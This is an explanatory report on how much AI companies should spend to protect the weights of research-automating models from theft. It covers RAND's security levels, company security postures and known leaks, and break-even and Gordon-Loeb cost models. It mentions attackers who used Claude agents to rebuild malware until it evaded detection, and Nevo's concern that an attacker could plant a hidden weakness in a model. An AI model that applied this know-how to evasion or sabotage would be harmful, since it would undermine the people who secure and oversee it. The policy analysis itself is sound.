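# How much to spend on protecting AI models that can do AI research from theft

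## What is being protected, from whom, and how well

Weight security aims to stop people from copying the files that make up a finished AI model. Companies have always had a commercial reason for it, since a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and a competitor would benefit from getting one for free. As models grew more capable, governments and security researchers began to treat it as a national security matter too. The newest reason is that the strongest models now do part of the work of building their successors, so a government or company that stole one could use it in its own AI programme. Nobody knows whether the thief's gain would keep growing or run out, and the answer directly affects how much a company should spend on preventing theft.

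### What a thief takes

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does its tasks well. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. For the largest models they take up terabytes, which is a lot to send out secretly over a network but fits on a few hard drives.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else a laboratory owns. Rebuilding a model from scratch takes chips, training data and the techniques its developers have accumulated. Nevo and colleagues cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the finished weights can skip training and needs only the model's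 architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway. Running a leading model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

A stolen copy is useful almost at once, and the thief can use it without the owner's restrictions. Much of what stops a public model from helping with an attack is a set of separate filters that the company runs around the model, which someone who copied the weights would not get. For example, the security blog rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, have identical weights, and that Fable 5 has more blocking filters.

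A company can change a leaked password, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. It may also not notice the theft for a long time, because copying leaves the original in place. The thief's advantage fades as newer models overtake the stolen one, usually within a year or so, unless the thief has by then used it to build something better.

The need for chips limits who could use a stolen model to do AI research. A handful of machines can run one copy, but a research programme would need thousands of copies, plus more chips for the experiments they design. States and large companies therefore have the most to gain from stealing a research model, although a smaller thief could sell the file to one of them or post it online.

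### Models that do AI research

A research-automating model can do a large share of AI research and engineering with little human help. No sharp line separates it from an ordinary coding assistant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which matches safeguards to risks, sets a threshold at AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. Doubling overall progress is harder, since researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for chips.

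In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its production systems, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The report also disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) described as one of many exploratory versions that the company trains for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for its researchers, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The test is rough, since the newer of the two released models scored lower, but Mowshowitz's conclusion that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2 does not depend on the exact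 scores. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, so they cannot train their own model on its answers (distillation), and copying the weights is close to the only way to get it.

How much a thief would gain from stealing the model depends on whether the initial research speed-up compounds or fades. The thief's laboratory would use the model to improve its own AI, which would then carry out the next round of research. If each improvement makes the next come sooner, the speed-up compounds, and a laboratory that started well behind could overtake the owner. If further improvements get harder faster than the research effort grows, the speed-up shrinks after some quick progress, and the owner might lose only some months of its lead.

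### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that Nevo and colleagues built at RAND. They interviewed 32 people, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. These range from exploiting outdated software to bribery, extortion, sending a spy to apply for a job, and taking over the site by military force. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, each able to do everything the class below it can.

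Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a company needs against the attacker class of the same number. A defence against an attack method is first required at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use that method. The resources below are RAND's rough upper bounds for a single operation, and the measures are typical examples from much longer lists.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can bring | Typical measures |
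|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Prompt software updates, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted storage, test attacks by hired hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million, or a job at the company | Few copies of the weights, access through software that resists copying |
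| SL4 | Ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million, help from the state | Encryption of weights even during use, tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand experts, years, $1 billion | Networks with no outside connection, purpose-built secure hardware |

A security level indicates how likely a theft is to succeed. RAND's scores estimate this for a single operation, so an attacker who can make many attempts has a better chance than the score suggests. Strong security in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a laboratory with excellent encryption and careless hiring is still easy to steal from.

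The most important step here is from SL3 to SL4, where the attacker changes from a criminal to a government. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for a state. The experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed a good deal about states, particularly about side-channel attacks (such as reading secrets from a machine's physical emissions) and how many unknown software flaws a state can exploit at will. The evidence for the upper end of the scale is therefore weaker than for the lower end. Nevo and colleagues thought that any error lay in underestimating the attackers, because states keep their best methods secret for years.

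AI has been blurring RAND's attacker classes since RAND drew them up. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacktivist, profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator who each used Claude to run campaigns against many victims, work that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware whenever it was detected. It also stole a drone maker's complete proprietary software kit, which is fairly similar to stealing a model. If a small team with a good model can do what ten experts did in 2024, RAND's headcounts overstate what an attack now requires, and a company that stays at SL3 by the 2024 list of measures is in practice falling below that level.

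### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well both companies protect themselves, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

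Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some merit, because an outsider cannot see how well a company enforces its access rules or how quickly its staff would spot an intruder, and could overrate or underrate either. It is a much weaker objection to the broader finding that neither company could reliably stop a capable state, because Anthropic had conceded this about itself four months earlier.

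In an appendix to its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its current protections as aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, rud.is noted. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

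Anthropic's ASL-3 standard can be confused with RAND's SL3, but the two differ on insiders. RAND includes disgruntled employees and other insiders in its third class of attacker. In its May 2025 update to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on insiders.

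Anthropic's account of its move to ASL-3 lists more than 100 controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only software from an approved list. Early versions of bandwidth limits slow the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to move files that large. How well these controls work is harder to judge, because the public version of the August report lists ten main controls but redacts the caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

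The public evidence about OpenAI is weaker. It consists of the newspaper's unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement, and the coverage contains no comparable admission from the company.

Anthropic also gave reasons to expect that protecting its models will get harder. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and it expects AI to strengthen attackers faster than defenders can respond. Its efforts to close off other ways of getting at the model, such as stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation, make theft more attractive to anyone still determined to get it.

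### Known thefts

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outside attacker broke into a leading AI company and stole a frontier model's weights. Press accounts of the December 2026 ratings warn about exposure but identify no stolen model.

Weights have also leaked by other routes. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model had leaked through an employee of one of its customers. Both leaks came through people the company had chosen to trust, without any hacking, and Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders leaves the same weakness open.

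In the recent incident closest to a theft, outsiders used a model but did not get its weights. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them reach Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. A company that needed a tip to find contractors using one of its best models might also need one to find a better-hidden intruder.

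It is therefore unclear how much the clean record should reassure us. Many of the national security experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A thief who wanted the weights for research would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The record is decent evidence that no criminal has stolen a frontier model and sold it or put it online, but weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

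### The choice

The companies therefore have roughly SL3 (baseline) protection, but they increasingly need SL4 or SL5 (strong) protection against the attackers they face. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen said that reaching strong protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. These steps could slow model development.

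Companies can't install an isolated network or a new kind of secure chip in the week they find that a model is good at AI research, and in 2024 RAND was already urging them to start investing immediately. But a company that builds everything early pays the full price to protect models that may never be valuable enough for a state to try to steal. Companies, and the governments that might compel or help them, have to decide how far beyond SL3 to go, and whether to do so now or wait until it is clear that a model can do AI research.

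## The decision as a calculation

Choosing between baseline and strong protection is a bet on whether the thief's gain would fade or compound. The bet can be written as one line of arithmetic with a few quantities, but all of them are guesses, so the result isn't enough to decide the matter. The arithmetic can still show how likely compounding would have to be to justify strong protection, and how much that threshold changes when one of the other guesses changes.

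### The break-even formula

A company can stay at baseline protection or pay for strong protection. A theft does damage Lf if the thief's gain fades and much larger damage Lc if it compounds. The company can't tell which will happen, so it gives compounding a probability p. Strong protection costs C, including the money and the research it slows down, and lowers the chance of theft by d. For example, if the chance falls from 50% to 20%, d is 0.3.

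The average damage from a theft is (1 − p) × Lf + p × Lc. Strong protection therefore pays for itself when

d × [(1 − p) × Lf + p × Lc] > C

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

break-even p = (C ÷ d − Lf) ÷ (Lc − Lf)

The term C ÷ d is the cost per theft prevented. If a company pays 10 for measures that would stop three thefts in every ten, it pays about 33 per theft prevented. The measures are worth buying if the average theft would do more than 33 in damage.

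Analysts of counterterrorism have used the same method for years. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) judged security measures by the damage an attack would do, its likelihood, how much the measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. When nobody can estimate the likelihood, an analyst can work out how high it would have to be for the measure to break even, and then judge whether that is believable. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* applies this to the extra money the United States spent on domestic security. To justify it, the measures would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded, each doing $100 million of damage. That is more than four attacks a day, which most readers can see is implausible. The break-even probability for weight security is harder to judge, because compounding is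 a single unknown fact about AI research and there is no yearly count to compare it with.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their ratios matter. Strong protection costs 10 and cuts the chance of theft from 0.5 to 0.2. A theft causes damage of 20 if the thief's gain fades and 1,000 if it compounds. The table shows the cost of protection plus the average damage from theft.

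| | Gain fades | Gain compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline protection | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Strong protection | 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 | 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210 |
| Net benefit of strong protection | −4 | +290 |

If the gain is sure to fade, strong protection costs 10 and prevents 6 of damage, a net loss of 4, so the company should stay at baseline. If the gain is sure to compound, strong protection costs the same and prevents 300 of damage, a net benefit of 290. Strong protection therefore breaks even when the probability that the gain compounds is 4 ÷ (4 + 290), or about 1.4%.

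On these numbers, someone who puts the chance of compounding at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy strong protection. Only someone confident that the chance is below about 1 in 70 should decline it. But the threshold is this low mostly because the calculation assumes that a compounding theft is fifty times as bad as a fading one, and the formula contains no evidence for that. The next table changes one number at a time.

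| Change to the example | Cost per theft prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1.4% |
| Strong protection cuts theft by only 0.05 | 200 | 18% |
| Strong protection costs 60 | 200 | 18% |
| A compounding theft does damage of 100 | 33 | 17% |
| A compounding theft does damage of 10,000 | 33 | 0.13% |
| A fading theft does damage of 40 | 33 | None: it always pays |

Cutting d to a sixth has the same effect as multiplying C by six, because only their ratio enters the formula. Someone who thinks a determined state would get through strong protection anyway can therefore arrive at the same threshold as someone who thinks strong protection would be ruinously expensive. At a threshold of 18%, the disagreement about p starts to matter, because many informed people could put p on either side of it. Later sections give separate estimates of d, C and p.

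As the last row shows, once a fading theft does more than 33 of damage, strong protection is worth its cost even if compounding is impossible. A company could reach that point if its models became valuable enough, commercially or militarily. Strong protection is much easier to justify if gains might compound, but the case for it doesn't strictly depend on that.

### When compounding also makes delay expensive

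The example so far assumes that strong protection has the same downside in both worlds. That is probably wrong, because part of the downside is slower research, and a delay sets a company back further when research gains compound. Suppose strong protection delays a company by three months. If its AI doubles in capability every year, the AI ends up 84% as capable as it would have been. If compounding has shortened the doubling time to three months, the same delay leaves the AI half as capable. During the delay, a competitor could overtake the company without stealing anything.

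If strong protection still costs 10 when gains fade but more when they compound, the loss in the fading world stays at 4, and the net benefit in the compounding world becomes 300 (the damage prevented) minus the higher cost.

| Cost of strong protection if gains compound | Net benefit if gains compound | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 1.4% |
| 150 | 150 | 2.6% |
| 250 | 50 | 7.4% |
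| 290 | 10 | 29% |
| 310 | −10 | None: it never pays |

At 310, strong protection loses 4 if gains fade and 10 if they compound, so no value of p can justify it. This undercuts the common argument that even a small chance of runaway gains justifies the strongest measures. Runaway gains increase the damage from a theft, but they also increase the losses from being slow, and the calculation has to include both.

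Making the harm from delay fifteen times as large, from 10 to 150, only moves the break-even probability from 1.4% to 2.6%. The threshold stays low until the harm from delay approaches all the damage that strong protection would prevent, and then it climbs very fast. An opponent of strong protection therefore has to claim that a few months' delay would do nearly as much harm as the expected harm from the thefts that protection would prevent, or more, and not only that delay would hurt more in a compounding world. Anyone who expects the owner to have a long lead will find that hard to believe, but it is quite plausible if several laboratories are within weeks of each other.

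### The Gordon-Loeb model

The break-even formula compares two fixed packages. Economists who study security usually start by asking how much a company should spend when it can choose any amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002) gave the standard answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*.

They considered one firm protecting one set of information against one threat over a single period. The information has a vulnerability v, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further protection. L is the damage a breach would do, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. If the firm spends an extra amount z, the chance of a successful attack falls to S(z, v). The firm then picks z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

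[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that some information is already perfectly safe and stays so, and that spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged. For all other information, each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the dollar before it, and enough dollars bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero. The firm can make itself harder to break into but can't reduce the number of attacks. It is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome and would treat a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad.

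The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. The amount depends on the shape of S. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L, and it is often much less. On one of their curves, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 should spend $100,000, or 25%, which is the largest share any firm on that curve should spend. If the expected loss is $200,000, the best spend drops to about $41,000, or 21%.

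Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the 37% ceiling holds for a much wider class of curves, those where each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. (Gordon and Loeb's own condition was weaker, because it concerned the amount of risk removed rather than the share.) Let z be the best spend and R the expected loss that remains at that spend. The last dollar spent prevents one dollar of loss, so it removes a share 1/R of what remains, and every earlier dollar removed at least that share. Working backwards from z to zero, the original expected loss must have been at least R × e^(z/R). The spend as a fraction of the original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which peaks at 1/e when z equals R. A firm at the ceiling spends 37% of its original expected loss on protection, remains exposed to another 37%,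 and comes out ahead by the remaining 26%.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In their second family of curves, very exposed information costs so much to secure that modest spending hardly helps. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing extra if vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. A company whose model weights a leading state could steal almost at will might be in that upper range, where the sensible choices are to spend heavily or to spend nothing extra.

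### Applying the ceiling to model weights

In the worked example, the baseline chance of theft is 0.5. If p is 5%, the average theft does damage of 69, so the expected loss is 34.5 and the Gordon-Loeb ceiling is about 12.7. Strong protection costs 10, which is below that ceiling. If p is zero, the expected loss is 10 and the ceiling is 3.7, so 10 is far too much to spend. The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion in both cases.

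The break-even formula and the spending ceiling give different answers at intermediate values of p. At p = 2%, strong protection costs 10 and prevents 11.9 of expected loss, so it is worth buying under the break-even formula. But the total expected loss is 19.8, which puts the ceiling at 7.3, below the cost. The cost stays above the ceiling until p reaches about 3.5%.

Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The break-even formula compares strong protection with baseline protection, whereas Gordon and Loeb looked for the best amount to spend. Suppose a company could buy any amount of security between the two packages, and each unit of money removed about 9% of the remaining risk. At p = 2%, the best spend would be about 6.5, which would cut the chance of theft to 28%. The total cost, counting protection and expected losses from theft, would be 17.4, compared with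 17.9 for strong protection and 19.8 for baseline protection.

Which side is right depends on whether useful partial measures exist. If they do, someone who compares only the two packages will sometimes buy too much. Otherwise, the ceiling is irrelevant and the break-even formula gives the right answer.

### Where the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling held for every curve that met their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't by constructing a curve on which the risk falls smoothly to zero as spending rises to a fixed sum b. On such a curve, the best spend can come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb had ruled out perfect safety, but Willemson showed that the 50% result holds without it. The best spend falls well short of b, so one can redraw the curve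 beyond the best spend to approach zero without reaching it.

Willemson then also dropped the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, and the limit rose to nearly 100%. In the extreme case, every dollar up to b removes almost the same amount of risk, so a firm that finds the first dollar worthwhile will also find nearly all the others worthwhile. If the expected loss is 34.5 and complete safety costs 33, the firm should spend close to 33.

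Such curves break Lelarge's condition, since each dollar removes a growing share of the risk that remains. Whether weight security follows such a curve depends on how thieves choose their route. Lelarge justified the condition by imagining a firm that buys independent protections, each of which an attacker has to get past, and buys the best value first. That describes several locks on one door, but RAND's 38 ways of stealing weights are closer to many separate doors. A state that can choose between a network intrusion, a bribed engineer and a compromised supplier will use whichever the company has left open, so closing most of them may achieve little until the company closes the last.

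In the most extreme version, the chance of theft stays at 0.5 until the company has spent the full 10, then drops to 0.2, so spending less has no benefit. A company should pay at most 60% of the expected loss, which is the share of the risk that strong protection removes (0.3 ÷ 0.5). Real weight security is presumably between the extremes, because closing the easy routes stops criminals and at least forces a state to work harder.

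Fixed costs also weaken the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm has some security already and can add to it gradually. If new measures carry a fixed cost, they noted, the best total spend rises by that amount. At p = 2%, a fixed cost of 4 would raise the ceiling in the example from 7.3 to 11.3, and strong protection at 10 would fit under it. A company can hire security staff one by one, but an isolated network for training and running models is a large fixed cost.

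Hardly any evidence exists on which curve is correct. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, examined the one empirical study that supported a particular family of curves, which used Japanese data on viruses spread by email. That study compared only Gordon and Loeb's two original families, so it couldn't show that either was right. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) described a review that also concluded that the shape is an empirical question and that many plausible shapes put the limit above 37%. The 37% figure is therefore a reasonable default for a firm protecting customer records, but a weak argument against strong protection for a model that can automate research.

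### What the calculations leave out

Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they had not modelled attackers who change strategy when the defender spends more. Adding such an attacker usually raises the best spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker and finds that the defender may do best by spending up to the entire potential loss, far more than 37% of the expected loss. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, modelled a contest in which both sides invest in AI, and the attacker's investment both strengthens its attacks and erodes the defences the company has already bought. The result is the same as Gordon and Loeb's if the attacker doesn't respond, but if it does, the defender should spend more than they recommended, even though each addition to the defences gives the attacker more to gain from eroding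 them. These results are theoretical and not based on data, but an attacker who responds is the more realistic assumption for a thief with a national budget.

The thief's response could also differ between the two worlds. A model whose gains compound is worth far more to the thief, who would try harder if they suspected that the gains compound. Suppose that in the compounding world strong protection lowers the probability of theft only from 0.9 to 0.8. The net benefit of strong protection then drops from 290 to 90, and the break-even probability rises from 1.4% to 4.3%. In this example, the stronger incentive to steal weakens the case for strong protection, because the thief would probably succeed either way.

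Strong protection is worth more against a thief who tries twice than against one who tries once, but it is worth less against one who tries many times, unless the company detects the early attempts and shuts the thief out. Suppose the 0.5 chance of theft at baseline and the 0.2 chance under strong protection apply to each attempt, and that attempts are independent. With two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% at baseline and 36% under strong protection. The gap widens from 30 points to 39, which lowers the break-even probability by about a quarter. With ten attempts, theft is nearly certain at baseline and 89% likely under strong protection. The gap shrinks to about 11 points, and the break-even probability is nearly three times as high as for a single attempt. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the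 original model to attacks that arrive in bunches, which fits intruders who return to a target they have already studied.

More than one thief may want the model's weights. Gordon and Loeb assumed in a footnote that a second breach does no further damage after the first. That assumption suits a leaked customer list, but a second government with the weights and enough chips could start its own research programme, so some of the damage would add up.

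If two companies have similar models and the thief needs only one, strong protection at the first company may just send the thief to the second. In that case, d is large for the first company but small for the world. Bono argues informally that this leads defenders to spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on shared defences, such as pooling what they know about attacks. For a government deciding whether to require strong protection, the relevant d is the one for all the leading companies together.

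Companies and governments also count different losses. Krutilla and colleagues summarised an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that includes damage to outsiders. When outsiders would lose more than about 1.72 times what the firm would, the ceiling on socially worthwhile spending exceeds the firm's entire expected loss. In the worked example, suppose the company would suffer only 100 of the 1,000 in damage from a compounding theft, and competitors, allies and the public would suffer the rest. The company's break-even probability is then 17%, while society's is still 1.4%. A company that put p at 5% could therefore decline strong protection in good faith, even though its government had good reason to want it.

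Gordon and Loeb's firm spends its money and sees the result within a single period, but secure buildings and hardware last for years and can protect several generations of AI models. Krutilla and colleagues changed Gordon and Loeb's model so that security equipment wears out gradually. Suppose the firm has an expected loss of $400,000 a year, its equipment loses 20% of its value annually, and it could earn 5% on its money elsewhere. It should then hold $300,000 of security equipment instead of $100,000, and replacing what wears out would cost $60,000 a year. In the break-even formula, C and the damage from theft therefore have to cover the same period. Comparing the whole price of a secure data centre with one year's risk of theft can make it look not worth building when it may well be.

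Finally, some of the losses aren't money. Gordon and Loeb measured damage in dollars and said their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, where a decision-maker would reasonably care about more than the average loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a follow-up guide to the model, acknowledges that firms struggle to value even ordinary information and to estimate the chance of a breach, and a shift in military power between states is much harder to value.

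Someone who can't put a price on such a loss can still estimate p and solve the formula for the damage that would justify strong protection. With the example's other numbers and a 10% chance of compounding, strong protection is worth buying if a compounding theft would be at least 15 times as bad as paying for the protection. At 1% the theft would have to be about 135 times as bad, and at 0.1% more than 1,300 times.

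## The case for the strongest protection now

In the worked example, even a small chance of compounding gains justifies strong protection. But its strongest advocates base their case more on timing than on the odds. They believe a company should protect the weights of a research-automating model at SL5, or as close to it as possible, and have that protection ready before the model exists.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of this case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

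### Why waiting for proof is too late

The argument starts from what a thief gains by stealing a model that can do AI research. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the United States more than $50 billion, as Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research recounted in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). China still had to build its own aircraft, whereas a stolen research model can start designing better models once the thief has enough chips.

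One theft could cancel a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. A 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American lead over China at about eight months (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). The report suggested that tighter controls on chips and on distillation might stretch the lead to more than two years, but a theft could wipe out that longer lead too.

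Aschenbrenner argues that the lead matters mostly because it gives a country time. A country that is one or two years ahead can spend an extra six months checking that a powerful system is safe, but one that is only a month or two ahead can't, and its rival will probably skip precautions too. On this view, a theft that shrinks the lead does serious harm even if the owner stays slightly ahead.

If gains compound, the loss is also permanent, because the thief soon has successors of its own and no longer needs the stolen file.

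SL5 takes years to build because it requires specially constructed buildings and AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force. Chip makers decide on such features years ahead, so a company has to press for them before the design is final. The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI's chief executive has set March 2028 as the target for a true automated researcher. Unless something changes, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5, according to the Task Force.

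A company that waits for proof of compounding will probably get it from the very model that a thief wants. Aschenbrenner described how the company would then have to either press on and let a rival steal the result, or stop until its security is ready and risk losing the lead anyway. This is the best part of the case because it doesn't require anyone to think compounding likely, only that the security would take longer to build than the warning allows.

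But this argument supports early preparation better than it supports running everything at SL5 today. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of choosing to. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States develop the tools now without necessarily deploying them all, since having the option doesn't itself slow AI progress. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American companies shouldn't advance the frontier at all until they are secure against states. Early preparation would cost far less than that, but it leaves a gap of up to six months during which the weights are still at the lower level.

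Companies would also need a rule for when to adopt SL5. Some supporters want it in place by the time AI makes AI research ten times as fast, which could mean two things. If software progress runs ten times as fast, a stolen model would be extremely valuable. If the model only supplies ten times as much research labour, progress may speed up far less, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Supporters tend to want SL5 in either case, followed soon afterwards by equal protection for research secrets and against spies who secretly use the model on the company's own machines. Anthropic's August estimate of less than a doubling is well short of either threshold.

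### A stolen research model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes such a theft month by month. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has SL3 protection and a model that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The government orders better security too late to stop China from stealing the model's weights in February 2027.

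The theft helps China less than Aschenbrenner's argument would suggest, even in a scenario that allows for runaway gains. Before the theft, the leading Chinese company was about six months behind OpenBrain. By August it is two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. But OpenBrain's research is now so fast that the shorter gap contains more progress. Six months at the earlier pace, 1.5 times normal, equaled nine months of ordinary research. Two months at 10 to 25 times normal equals 20 to 50.

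The scenario fits Aschenbrenner's other worry better. With the two countries only two months apart, American officials ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks press for action against Taiwan. The scenario is informed guesswork, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, and its writers have since moved their timelines later. It is mainly useful here for showing that a thief short of chips may gain much less than the whole lead.

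### What has happened since 2024

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without anyone publicly identifying such a leak, though states rarely disclose successful espionage. Security has improved since then. Aschenbrenner compared the laboratories to startups that could barely keep out amateurs, while the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. But a determined intruder can still get in. Harjas notes that in July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts.

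The copying that American agencies have documented is distillation. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that this was the core of their development strategy. This is good evidence that rivals want these models' capabilities, but it also means they can get much of what they want without stealing any weights. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead, almost as much as the current lead itself. For public models, then, weight security blocks only one of two major ways to copy capabilities. It matters more for unreleased research models, which outsiders can't query.

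Aschenbrenner also didn't think that weights were the urgent problem in 2024. He argued that stealing GPT-4 would have helped China little, whereas algorithmic secrets, the techniques for building better models, could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. His historical example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly kept his graphite measurements secret in 1940. German scientists had made a faulty measurement, and without Fermi's result to correct it they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. But Fermi's secret could fit in a letter, and most measures that stop someone from moving a file of several terabytes would not stop an employee from describing an idea to an outsider.

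### Supporters who don't need compounding

Fist and colleagues accept that limited chips or diminishing returns might mean full automation of AI research only keeps progress on its current trend. They chose recommendations that would be useful even if the risks of automation turned out to be small. They want American agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights at SL4 or SL5, and to build a prototype cluster to which a company could move a very sensitive model in an emergency. They cite a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof-of-concept facility. A foreign government would make such a model a priority target, they argue, because it could use the model to automate the training of its own, and the model would be worth stealing even if the gain later faded. But a prototype falls far short of getting every leading company to SL5, so the report supports early groundwork better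 than it supports the full programme.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, bases a similar case on military and commercial rivalry. A stolen internal model could help China reach parity in AI, find unknown software flaws, and train small, cheap models that undercut American companies. Nevo adds the risk of sabotage. An attacker who can alter a model could plant a hidden weakness for use in wartime, and the company's profits wouldn't suffer in the meantime. Strong protection also guards against sabotage, but the break-even formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only thefts.

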